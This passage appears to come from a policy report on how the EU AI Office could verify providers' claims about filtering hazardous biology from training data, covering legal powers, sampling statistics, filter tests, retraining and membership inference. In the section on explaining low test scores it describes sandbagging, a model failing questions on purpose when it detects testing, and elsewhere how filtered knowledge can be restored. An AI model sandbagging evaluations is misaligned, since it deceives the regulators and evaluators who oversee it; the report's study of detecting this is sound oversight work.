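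The Digital Services Act doesn't close this gap either. The Commission supervises very large platforms and search engines under that law, and some companies build AI systems into them. But according to recital 32 of the 2026 amendments, the Commission can use information from a case under either the Digital Services Act or the AI Act to enforce the other only if the company agrees, and a company that has made misleading claims about its filter is unlikely to agree.

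### Would the Commission need the data?

A provider would probably first contest necessity, arguing that because filtering is optional, its filter has no bearing on compliance. That would be a good argument if the provider had never relied on the filter, but a poor one if it had cited the filter to argue that the model's risks were acceptable or described it in its technical documentation, because the Commission has to assess whether those statements are accurate.

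The documentation duties expressly include how the provider curated its data, so a company would go too far if it argued that Article 2(8) exempts filtering entirely. That article excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. It may protect a model that a company trains on unfiltered data only for comparison and never releases. The Commission could probably ask for the results of that experiment, but it would struggle to demand the comparison model itself, because Article 92 gives access only to the model under evaluation.

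Proportionality is a better objection, at least to handing over everything. The Commission has to choose the least intrusive request that would answer its question, and the first recital of the implementing regulation refers to proportionality. If logs would show which files the filter skipped, the Commission should ask for the logs before asking for the files.

The size of the training data is less of an obstacle to inspection than it seems. The *Model Documentation Form* uses a dataset of 1.5 × 10^13 tokens as its example. At about four bytes per token, that is about 60 terabytes of plain text, which would fit on a few large hard drives. Reading all of it would be harder, but a regulator would only need a sample to estimate what a filter missed.

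### Trade secrets and personal data

A provider's choice of training data can be one of its most valuable secrets, but confidentiality rules mainly restrict what the Commission may do with the information it obtains. They don't give providers a general right to withhold it. During formal proceedings, the Commission can require a provider to justify its claims of secrecy document by document, so claiming an entire dataset as a trade secret would require extensive justification. If the provider doesn't justify a claim, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

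Personal data is a more awkward problem because text from the web contains names, addresses and people's accounts of their illnesses. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force, so the company needs a legal ground to share this text and the Commission needs one to read it. A binding request would normally give the company its ground, because it would be legally obliged to answer. But that obligation exists only if Article 91 covers training documents. If that is unclear, the company could refuse on data protection grounds, and the dispute would again be about what "information" means.

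A narrow request would make this easier to resolve. For example, the Commission could ask only for documents that the classifier scored close to the threshold, and let the company remove irrelevant names. But the company would then choose what to black out, which is a problem if the Commission suspects it of hiding something.

### The security of hazardous files

We think the most serious objection is that a provider might reasonably refuse to email Brussels the documents its filter removed. Hazardous biology is scattered among harmless text on the web, but a good filter gathers it into one collection, and an attacker who stole a copy could use it to retrain an open model. The provider might also have already deleted the collection.

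The implementing regulation has no special rules for submitting training data. Companies normally have to send documents digitally, and may use registered mail or deliver them by hand only if digital transmission is impossible or exceedingly difficult. The regulation also treats a file as not received if it contains malware, so a company that had filtered out malicious code couldn't properly submit a sample of what it had removed.

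The Commission's experts could read the files on the provider's own machines, without taking copies. The Commission must check experts' security protocols before it appoints them. But the provisions on setting the terms of access are in the rules for evaluations under Article 92, where the argument for reaching the data is weakest. The argument is stronger under Article 91, but that article is mainly designed for companies to send answers to the Commission.

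### Who would settle the question

It is undecided whether the powers reach the training data. Neither the Act nor the implementing regulation settles this, and the powers are so new that the EU's courts have had almost no time to interpret them. The Commission must issue a formal decision to demand access to a model, and the provider could challenge that decision before the Court of Justice. A dispute about an Article 91 request could reach the Court if the Commission fined a provider for refusing to hand over a sample.

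Both sides have reasons to avoid that. The Commission might lose, and every other provider would then know that its data was out of reach. The provider would risk a heavy fine and would have to explain publicly why it didn't want a regulator to see the evidence for its safety claim. We expect the first inspection of a filter's output, if there is one, to happen by agreement, with the provider showing a limited sample on its own computers.

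## What an inspection of the data and the filter could establish

A small sample of the training data can expose a bad filter, but confirming that a filter is good takes a very large sample. This section assumes that the AI Office has settled the legal questions and that a provider lets the Office's experts see the data, the processing logs and the filter. The experts could then read a random sample of the documents the filter kept, run known hazardous documents through the filter, and compare the logs and code with the provider's report.

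### Sampling what the filter kept

Let r be the residual rate, the share of retained documents that are still hazardous. One random draw is harmless with probability 1 − r, and n draws are all harmless with probability (1 − r)^n. The chance of finding at least one hazardous document is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^n

For this to reach 95%, (1 − r)^n has to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/r draws when r is small.

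Suppose the invented company from the earlier sections collected 10 billion documents, of which 1 million are hazardous. If its filter really caught 95% of these, 50,000 remain, a residual rate of about 5 in a million. The inspectors would need to draw about 600,000 documents, and should expect about three of them to be hazardous.

Three finds would be consistent with any recall from roughly 85% to 99%. But if the filter had caught only half of the hazardous documents, 60,000 draws would probably turn up at least one, and 600,000 would turn up about 30, far too many for the company's claim of 95% recall.

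At two minutes per document, one expert would need more than ten years to read 600,000 documents, so the inspectors would screen them with software first. A tool with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 600 harmless documents along with the three hazardous ones. An expert could read all of these in a few days. But that rate is optimistic, since the keyword blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues would flag about 50,000 documents in a sample of this size, and about 5,600 would remain after their classifier checked them at a threshold of 0.5.

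The screening tool will also miss some documents. If the inspectors used the provider's own classifier, they would find almost nothing, because it would pass the same documents again. They need a different tool and should also read some of the documents it clears.

Lawyers have used this kind of sampling for years. After software picks out the relevant documents for a lawsuit, they can run an elusion test, which checks a random sample of the documents it left out. *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, an article by the law firm Hunton, reports that one court found such a test a reasonable and proportional way to learn whether agreed keywords had missed anything. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, a professional body for electronic evidence, explains that the test is appealing because measuring recall from random samples is burdensome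 when relevant documents are very rare.

But a filter can leave a low residual rate and still have poor recall. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes a 2024 study in which Grossman and four colleagues compared two ways of estimating recall in a real document review. Estimates based only on an elusion sample were sometimes much too high. In one instance, the estimate was 94%, while a fuller sampling method gave 65%. The problem is worse with hazardous text because it is so rare. Even without a filter, 99.99% of the invented company's documents would be harmless. A provider could truthfully report that figure, and anyone who didn't know the starting rate could mistake it for evidence that the filter worked.

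The inspectors can learn more from a sample by drawing separately from each phase and source. In the final phase of O'Brien and colleagues' training data, academic papers made up 23% of the tokens, while the main phase consisted of web pages. If one in 1,000 papers in the invented company's unfiltered final phase were hazardous, inspectors who drew 3,000 of those papers would very likely discover the mistake.

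### Testing the filter with known documents

To measure recall directly, the inspectors would need a few hundred hazardous documents from the unfiltered collection. If one document in 10,000 is hazardous, finding 300 by random draws would take about 3 million draws. Assembling 300 hazardous documents from elsewhere and running them through the filter would take much less work. If the filter catches 285 of them, its estimated recall is 95%, with a margin of error from roughly 92% to 97%. In the invented example, that means between 30,000 and 80,000 hazardous documents remain.

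This is a tighter estimate than the 600,000 draws gave, but it holds only if the test documents resemble the real ones. Chen and colleagues used answers to exam questions as their artificial documents. A filter that detects tidy answers like these may miss a badly scanned paper or a forum thread in Russian.

O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents in their tests, but this is weak evidence of its recall on ordinary web pages, which made up most of the training data. Of the 10,809 hazardous documents in their larger test set, about 2,400 were scientific papers and another 7,300 were versions of those papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. The remaining 1,027 were web documents that the team had chosen from those the blocklist had already flagged. This was a sensible way to train the classifier, which only sees flagged documents,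 but it meant the blocklist couldn't miss any of them. Adding them raised its measured recall from 98.02% to 98.21%, as a perfect score on them would.

If a blocklist catches a paper on a particular virus, it will probably also catch a lecture rewritten from that paper. A test set of 300 documents derived from 75 papers therefore contains less information than 300 unrelated documents, and the true margin of error is wider than the usual formula gives.

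Developers often report an F1 score instead of recall. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their document classifier had an F1 score of 0.941, and their token classifier had a score of 0.894. With an F1 score of 0.94, recall could be anywhere from 89% to 100%. In the invented example, a filter with that score could miss anywhere from zero to about 110,000 hazardous documents, so the AI Office should ask for recall.

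Hazardous passages can also appear in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English web pages that contained occasional French phrases. Inspectors could hide some of their test passages in long, ordinary documents to see whether the filter still finds them.

The provider shouldn't see the test documents in advance, or it could add their vocabulary to the blocklist. The AI Office might also lack the expertise or security clearance to write some of them. Anthropic's *Nuclear Safeguards for AI* describes a process the Office could partly copy. The US National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of test cases without either side revealing its secrets. Anthropic's classifier detected 94.8% of the queries about nuclear weapons, with no false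 alarms. However, that classifier screens users' questions rather than training documents, and synthetic test cases have the same weakness here as in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

### What counts as hazardous

All these figures depend on what the provider and the inspectors mean by "hazardous". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its model, has a section on filtering pretraining data for safety. The filters it describes removed duplicates, personal data and "not safe for work" content. The developer plans to add detection tailored to individual harms. A reader who saw only the section's heading might assume that the developer had removed weapons-related text.

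O'Brien and colleagues took their definition of hazardous content from a benchmark, a standard set of exam questions about biology that could be misused. They counted the papers behind the questions as hazardous, but not papers on general biology. The examples they published from their 6,178 blocklist terms include several dangerous viruses, but also "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". They say they didn't try to settle where a real deployment should draw the boundary.

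Suppose the AI Office's virologists used a broader definition of "hazardous" than the invented company, and counted another million documents on general techniques for modifying viruses. The company's filter wasn't designed to find these and catches only 30% of them. The filter and the data haven't changed, but under the new definition the filter has caught 1.25 million of 2 million hazardous documents, so its recall is 62.5% instead of 95%. The residual rate rises from 5 to 75 in a million, and the inspectors need 40,000 draws instead of 600,000 to find an example.

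Neither definition is wrong, so a poor result wouldn't necessarily show that the company had misled anyone. The inspectors should check the company's claim using the definition the company used when it made the claim. They can use their own definition to judge whether the filter was adequate, but they should write it down before they open the sample. They should also have two specialists label the same documents independently. If the specialists often disagree, nobody can measure recall to within a few percentage points.

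Rathi and Radford point out that classifiers detect text about a subject, but some text improves a model's abilities in that subject without being about it. Even a perfect topic filter can therefore leave such text in the training data.

### Comparing the logs and code with the report

Logs can reveal gaps that a random sample would probably miss. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists records that developers could attach to a model file, including:

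- the versions of the datasets and how the developer sampled from them;
- the version of the training code;
- a checksum of the training logs, which changes if anyone edits them.

With similar records for the filter, the inspectors could follow each batch of documents from collection to training. In an afternoon, they could find files with no matching filter run, such as those from the invented company's final phase.

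The inspectors could also compare the number of documents removed with the numbers in published experiments. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a keyword filter that removed text about AI to test how such text affects a model's behaviour. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text, as Rathi and Radford did.

| Experiment | Target | Filter | Share removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
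| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology | Keywords | 8.42% of documents in the main phase, 9.36% in the final phase |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology | Keywords, then a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.94% in the main phase, 2.02% in the final phase |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | Text about AI | Keywords | 9.30% of data in the main phase, 7.88% in the next |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | Classifier | 20% of tokens |

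These rates vary too much to serve as a standard. They mostly reflect how broad the target is and how much harmless text the developer was willing to lose. If the invented company's filter had 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would remove about 11 million documents, or 0.11% of the collection, and more than nine in ten of them would be harmless. A cruder filter that removed 8% of the collection could easily have lower recall.

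Removal counts for each source are more useful than the size of the final dataset. If a filter removed nothing from an archive of virology papers, the provider should be able to explain why. Developers often replace what they remove, so a dataset can be the same size before and after heavy filtering. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, so that the filtered data would still contain plenty of science. *Alignment Pretraining* used random documents from those it had kept.

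A filter's threshold also means little without the classifier it belongs to. O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0105 for their main experiments, and Chen and colleagues used 0.939, but the two classifiers produce different scores, so comparing the thresholds doesn't show which filter was stricter. The inspectors would do better to rerun the logged version of the filter on a random part of the raw data and check whether it removes the same documents. This would take little computing power. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their entire collection in about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, so one chip could filter 1% of it in little more than a day.

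An inspector could also use the training logs to check how much text a model was trained on. O'Brien and colleagues trained for 119,209 steps in the main phase, with about 4.19 million tokens per step, which comes to the 500 billion tokens they report. If a provider's total were far larger than the amount of text it had declared, the provider would have to show that it had trained the model on some documents more than once. This check wouldn't detect a small undeclared collection, because the collection would be smaller than the rounding error in the total.

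All of these records come from the provider. A checksum shows that a log has not changed since the provider calculated the checksum, so one from the week of the training run is much stronger evidence than one from the week before the inspection. Even an authentic, complete log shows only that the filter ran.

### How filtered material can come back

A provider can filter its pretraining data well and later reintroduce the same knowledge. Developers also train models on text written by other models, and on questions and answers for fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour. If this data bypasses the filter, the model may still learn the hazardous material even though the provider's statement about its pretraining data remains true.

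The simplest way for filtered knowledge to return is through plain text. A model trained on a virology paper can rewrite it as a lecture, as O'Brien and colleagues' work on their test set shows. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) notes that if a model can recite its training data, any model that learns from its outputs will be exposed to that data. A provider might also restore the knowledge on purpose. Rathi and Radford suggest that developers could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a more capable one retrained on the missing material. Inspectors would then have to ask which version the filtering claim describes.

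Sampling can find hazardous text in these later collections if the inspectors include them. It wouldn't find subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment, in which a "teacher" model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes starts to love cats too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary text unrelated to its favourite animal. Training on the paraphrases still raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points, and strict filtering of the paraphrases didn't prevent the effect. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that behaviour linked to a benchmark can also pass from teacher to student through numbers.

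We wouldn't give this too much weight yet. A fondness for dolphins is very different from knowledge of a laboratory protocol, and transfer through paraphrases has been shown only when teacher and student were the same model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute method of fine-tuning, which would make it less relevant to pretraining. As an easy precaution, the AI Office can still ask which models wrote the synthetic data and whether those models' own training data went through the filter.

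In reinforcement learning, a model improves through trial and error and produces much of the text itself during training. There may be no fixed collection to sample beforehand, so inspectors would have to rely on whatever the provider had saved.

### Did the inspected data train the released model?

The provider could have trained the released model on data it didn't show the inspectors, even if they find very few hazardous documents, the filter catches 285 of their 300 test documents, and the logs match the report. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer that trains a model first on its own private collection and then on the approved data.

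Researchers have proposed ways to check whether a model was trained on a given dataset. In one, the developer gives the checker copies of the model saved at intervals during training, with a record of the data used between them. The checker repeats some of these stretches of training and sees whether the results match. Repeating all of them would mean training the model again, which no regulator could afford for a leading model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a less expensive way to get evidence. A model does unusually well on text for a short time after training on it, so the saved copies can show whether a particular document was in the data at that point.

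Such methods are better at showing that a model learned from a document than at showing that it didn't, and a filtering claim is about what the model didn't learn from. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as a separate problem for future research. It also notes that Choi and colleagues' method doesn't work if the developer doesn't know all the data before training, as in reinforcement learning. Developers could partly address these problems by making cryptographic commitments to their data and saved models as they train, as *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes, but they can't do this for a training run that has already finished.

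## What tests on the finished model can show about filtering

Experts who test the released model are examining the product itself, so they don't have to ask whether the provider showed them the right data. Their tests can show how much knowledge of dangerous biology the model contains. But they can't easily show why it contains that amount, which they would need to do to confirm that filtering made the model safer.

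### The tests that providers already owe

Companies that signed the Code's safety chapter must test both a model with systemic risk and their safeguards before launch. Appendix 3.3 (Samwald et al.) requires them to examine a safeguard more thoroughly the more they rely on it in deciding to accept the risk. A company that relies on refusal training and monitoring may therefore do little to test its filter. The invented company from earlier sections must do more because it cites its filter as a reason the risk is acceptable. It must check whether the filter worked as planned and whether the benefit survives attacks such as retraining.

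Under Appendix 3.4, the people who run these tests should receive adequate access to the model and, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards and the relevant training data. They should also have enough time, which for most risks means at least 20 business days. Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent outside evaluators. A signatory must involve such evaluators unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer compared with an earlier one, or an early search finds nobody qualified.

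Outside evaluators could therefore see training data that the AI Office might struggle to obtain. But the signatory decides what access is appropriate, and evaluators testing a model's answers about pathogens may not think to ask for the data.

Under Measure 7.3(1), the signatory reports all the results that matter for understanding the risks, how it obtained and scored them, and what access the evaluators had. The AI Office can therefore at least tell whether any evaluator saw training data. The minimum of five random samples from each relevant test is very low. If one answer in ten was a refusal or garbled text, five samples would include no such answer 59% of the time, while 50 would almost certainly include at least one. When a developer claims that a model lacks certain knowledge, the office should ask for more samples.

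After launch, under Measure 3.5, signatories give some independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for similarly safe or safer models. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. If a supposedly filtered model can provide a lot of information about pathogens, the public might first learn of it from these evaluators.

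### A helpful-only version is still a filtered one

The version with the fewest safeguards is often a helpful-only version, which has had no refusal training. It does not refuse questions, so its mistakes are better evidence of missing knowledge than a refusal would be. But it comes from the same pretraining run as the public version, so neither version was pretrained on any documents the provider filtered out beforehand.

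The Code asks signatories to compare, in the Model Report, a model's risks with its safeguards in place against its risks when testers have drawn out its full abilities. This comparison can show how much refusal training and monitoring help, but not what the filter contributed, because nobody can switch off a pretraining filter after training.

To measure that, the provider needs a second model trained in the same way on unfiltered data, which the Code doesn't require. For a leading model, this would roughly double the cost of training, and the provider would then have to guard a more dangerous model that it never meant to sell. An older, unfiltered model from the same provider is a poor substitute because it probably also differs in size, data and training methods.

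Small twins take little computing to train, however. O'Brien and colleagues calculate that each of their models took 3.14 × 10^22 operations. Two such models would take about 0.6% of the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk, so any company that trains at that scale could run the experiment.

Outsiders don't know which companies filter their training data. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, said of the large developers, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." She attributed their silence to competition and worries about copyright. Her team also found that none of the leading developers that had mentioned filtering gave precise details of how they evaluated its success.

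### What matched models have shown

The researchers who published such comparisons kept everything except the data as similar as they could. O'Brien and colleagues trained one 6.9-billion-parameter model on unfiltered data and four on filtered data, all with the same architecture and the same amount of training text. The four filtered models differ in whether the team filtered the data for each training phase with the blocklist alone or with both the blocklist and the classifier.

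The team tested them with WMDP-Bio, the public multiple-choice benchmark from which it had taken its definition of hazardous content. Someone who always picks the longest answer scores 46% on this benchmark, and the team had trained its unfiltered model only until it reached about 50%. A model with almost no relevant knowledge could therefore score nearly as high on the full set as the unfiltered one.

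The team made two better tests from the same questions. The first, "robust multiple choice" in the table, keeps the 868 questions left after the team dropped those that three other language models could answer from the choices alone. The second, "separate answers", has 1,076 questions. The testers don't show the model the choices side by side, but calculate which answer it gives the highest probability. Guessing gives 25% on both tests, and also on the weapons questions of Chen and colleagues.

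| Experiment | Test of the filtered subject | Unfiltered | Filtered | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Biology, robust multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% to 36.8% | 44.9% unfiltered, 43.2% to 44.8% filtered |
| O'Brien and colleagues, the same models | Biology, separate answers | 36.3% | 24.4% to 26.8% | As above |
| Chen and colleagues, size undisclosed | Weapons, multiple choice | 33.7% | 30.8% | No significant drop |
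| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion parameters | Two medical exams | Well above the filtered models | Around chance | No noticeable drop outside biology and medicine |

The two biology tests give different results for the same filter. Filtering with the blocklist alone removed about 42% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing on robust multiple choice, and all of it when the testers scored the answers separately. A provider could truthfully report either result. The four filtered models' scores are too close to rank the filters with this number of questions.

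The drop that Chen and colleagues measured is small but probably real. They report each score as accurate to within 0.4 points, and if that is a standard error, the 2.9-point gap is about five times what chance would typically produce. Their unfiltered model already scored close to what guessing would give, so there was little knowledge for the filter to prevent. An outsider who saw the filtered model's 30.8% without its unfiltered twin's score couldn't have told whether filtering had lowered the score by three points, by thirty or not at all.

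Rathi and Radford tested how the effect of filtering changes with model size, using models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered medical content because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Filtering had a greater effect in larger models. When they removed whole medical documents from the training data, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. When they instead removed individual medical words and phrases, an unfiltered model needed less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power to match it.

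Even a thirtyfold setback might not be enough for a very large model. If the same factor applied to a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, that model would predict text on the filtered subject as well as an unfiltered model trained with 10^25, the systemic-risk threshold. This is only an illustration, because the factor grew with model size in the experiments and predicting text isn't the same as helping someone build a weapon.

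Larger models might also learn more from what a filter misses. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is unclear whether larger models that learn more from each example need more extensive filtering. A provider therefore can't assume from a result on a 6.9-billion-parameter model that the same filter would work as well in its flagship model.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to limit harmful abilities better when it targets a broad field of knowledge rather than a narrow behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect something similar, because other teams that filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to attack. The encouraging results on biology are therefore only weak evidence about the Code's own example of filtering, which targets a behaviour.

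### What happened after retraining

Teaching a model something new should take longer than restoring something it had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues based their retraining test on this reasoning, and ran it for about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. They described the filtered models as resistant to this training but not immune, because all the models' scores on hazardous biology rose but the filtered models still scored lower than the others.

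The team doesn't consider the 300 million tokens it used a large amount. An attacker who can run 100 steps of training can usually run several thousand more at little extra cost. The team thinks good training text would be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and they are a fairly harmless stand-in for what an attacker would want.

Other experiments make filtering look less durable. The largest model that Glarou and Jaggi trained without medical text, with 1.03 billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as its unfiltered counterpart. O'Brien and colleagues used about 3,000 times as much text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* also reports reversing filtering with relatively few resources, though in only one architecture and using indirect measures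 of ability.

These results don't necessarily conflict. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it needs facts to answer exam questions. A provider that says its filter withstands retraining should state the measure it used, the size of the model and the amount of text. Size matters because larger models relearned the filtered subject with a smaller share of the computing used in their original training, as Rathi and Radford found.

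### What happened when the model could look things up

For another test, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. In the "closed-book" version, the tested model sees only the question. In the "open-book" version, the prompt also contains the abstract, which makes the answer easy to find. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well on the open-book version.

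A filter therefore gives little protection in a product that can search the web for the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues add that such a product may not help an attacker much, since the attacker could run the same search. That argument is reasonable for a single fact in a paper's abstract, but weaker for a capable model that can find, compare and explain dozens of papers.

Appendix 3.2 of the Code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to test a model with tools like those it will have in use. The open-book result suggests that testers should also run the questions closed-book, because that score is better evidence about the filter, even though the score with tools is better evidence about how dangerous the model is.

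### What else could explain a low score

Suppose the AI Office's experts test the helpful-only version of the invented company's model, and it fails nearly every question about dangerous pathogens. The company says its filter is the reason, but there are several other possible explanations.

The company might have used unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried this on their unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous text. The model then scored about the same as the filtered models, slightly lower on multiple choice and slightly higher when the testers scored each answer separately. An outsider couldn't have told from these scores which model had never been trained on the papers.

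Two further tests did distinguish the filtered models from those with circuit breaking. When the team retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models showed no more knowledge of hazardous biology than before. The models with circuit breaking also did badly on the open-book questions, even though the answer was provided. The Wikipedia test is especially attractive for a regulator because it requires no dangerous text. The experts would need the model's weights, which the Commission can demand, or some other way to retrain the model.

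These tests may not always give such a clear answer. When Rathi and Radford used a different unlearning technique, restoring a model trained without medical documents took only 1.5 times as much medical text as restoring the unlearned one. Companies can also combine the methods. O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to some of their filtered models, and those failed the open-book questions too.

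Refusals are easier to deal with. The helpful-only version should give few of them, and testers can calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer without asking it to write one. Samwald and colleagues also require enough engineering support to find refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. But a refusal isn't evidence of hidden knowledge either. Rathi and Radford trained models without medical words and phrases. After refusal training, these models refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, although they could hardly have answered them.

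A model may also fail because it is weak in general. Rathi and Radford's smaller models did so badly on medical exams, even without filtering, that the exams couldn't show whether filtering had an effect. Testers should therefore include questions on ordinary biology and chemistry. If a model does well on those but fails the hazardous questions, general weakness alone is a poor explanation, though the hazardous questions may be harder.

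Some models may perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might do this because it detects that it is being tested, or because a dishonest company has trained it to fail certain questions. The Code requires signatories to use methods that minimise the risk of such deception. Retraining the model on a few similar questions with correct answers may reveal hidden knowledge, but if the score stays low, testers still can't be sure that the model lacks the knowledge.

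Finally, a test may overstate how well a filter works if the filter targets the test's own sources. O'Brien and colleagues counted the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions as hazardous, so their filter may have been less effective on hazardous subjects that the questions don't cover. The AI Office's experts should write new questions and keep them from the provider.

| Possible cause of a low score | Helpful test | Remaining doubt |
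| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlearning | Retrain on harmless text; ask open-book questions | The company may have combined it with filtering |
| Refusal | Use the helpful-only version; calculate the probability of each answer | Small, if testers read enough of the outputs |
| Weak ability | Ask about ordinary biology and chemistry | The hazardous questions may be harder |
| Sandbagging | Retrain on similar questions with correct answers | Large, since the model may still be hiding something |
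| A filter built around the test | Write new questions | The new questions may also miss some subjects |

Even if the experts could rule out everything in the table, they would know only that the hazardous knowledge was probably never in the model. The company might have left it out without any safety filter, for example by training mostly on computer code and novels.

### What else could explain a high score

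If the model answers most of the questions correctly, the filter may have missed too much. But even a filter with 95% recall would leave 50,000 hazardous documents in the invented company's data, and nobody knows how many it takes to teach a large model the answers.

The model, if capable enough, may also have worked out some answers from harmless text, much as a virologist can deduce things that a textbook doesn't state. Researchers have found that language models can combine hints from different documents into a conclusion that no single document states. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats as open questions when a model could gain dangerous abilities this way and how much data that would take.

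The model might also have gained the knowledge after pretraining, through fine-tuning or text written by another model. The experts can check this if the company saved a copy of the model at the end of pretraining. If that copy can't answer the questions and the released model can, the company should look for the cause in its later training.

High scores can also overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues also trained some of their filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, hoping to suppress more dangerous knowledge. The models' scores on the hazardous questions often rose. The false documents can't have taught them the right answers, so the team suspects that familiarity with biological language helped the models guess. Because WMDP is public, a model may also have seen its questions during training. Unpublished, open-ended questions would reduce both problems, but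 experts would have to grade the answers.

### Which claims a test can refute

Tests on the model are best at refuting claims about a filter's effect. If the helpful-only version gives correct, detailed answers to new questions from virologists, the claim that the model knows little about dangerous pathogens is false. The company's claims about process and coverage could still be true, because the model may have learned from documents the filter missed or from harmless ones.

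In some cases, a test could also contradict a company's statement about its data. If a model reproduces several distinctive paragraphs from a paper that the company says it removed, the text must have been in the training data. The company could reply that it removed the original and the paragraphs came from another website that quoted them, but the filter would still have missed that copy.

Confirming any of these claims is much harder. If the invented company's unfiltered final phase contained only a few hazardous papers, the model might still fail the experts' questions, and the test would seem to support a false statement. A low score also doesn't fully establish that the model lacks the knowledge, because a better method might extract more, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge about their own attacks.

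The AI Office would therefore get the most from these tests by using them to decide what to ask next. If a model scores much higher than expected from its provider's description of the filtering, the office has good reason to request the filter's logs. If the model scores low, the office should ask whether the provider trained any comparison models without the filter, even small ones, and what they scored.

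### Looking for traces of particular documents

Membership inference is a different kind of test, meant to establish whether a given document was in a model's training data. Models tend to predict text better if they have trained on it, so a tester measures how well the model predicts the document and judges whether it does better than it would have without training on it. But a model can also predict a document well without having trained on it, if the document is simple or resembles many others.

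The strongest methods deal with this by training comparison models, some with the document and some without it. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied one of these methods to models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and trained the comparison models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The method could do better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the probability that the method scores a random training document higher than a random document from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

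Suppose the invented company collected 1,000 hazardous documents. Its filter removed 950, and the model trained on the other 50. The experts test all 1,000 using a method with an AUC of 0.7, set to wrongly flag 5% of the documents the model never saw. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the method would flag about 48 of the removed documents and only 9 of the 50 that got through. The company could rightly say that its filter had removed most of the flagged documents.

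The experts would probably do worse with a leading commercial model. Training even one comparison model of that size would cost as much as training the original, so they would have to use methods that don't need comparison models. Hayes and colleagues describe these weaker methods as brittle and their success as close to arbitrary.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports more encouraging results for a simple method based on short sequences of words. But it cites a 2024 paper by Jie Zhang and colleagues, *Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data*. To prove that a model was trained on a document, a tester would have to know how often the method wrongly flags that document, which again requires a twin model, this time trained without it.

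The experts might learn more by testing documents as a group. They could compare the average score of 1,000 hazardous papers with that of 1,000 similar papers that the model can't have seen. At an AUC of 0.7, this test should reveal a filter that had missed half of the papers, because small differences add up over many documents. The test couldn't distinguish a filter that caught 95% from one that caught everything. Suitable comparison papers would also be hard to find. Papers published after the training run are certain to be new to the model, but they may be harder to predict because they discuss newer research.

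Even a perfect method could show only whether particular documents were in the training data, while safety depends on what the model learned. For example, it could show that a virology paper was missing, even though the model had learned the same technique from a review article.

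## How the AI Office has used its powers so far

By early December 2026, the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies. We know of no case in which it has evaluated a model under Article 92, issued a decision requiring access to one, opened formal proceedings against a model provider or imposed a fine. No published description of the requests mentions data filtering as a safety measure.

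### The date of the first requests

Lawyers disagree about when the office sent its first requests. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, and Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, a law firm's monthly summary, both give 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent them.

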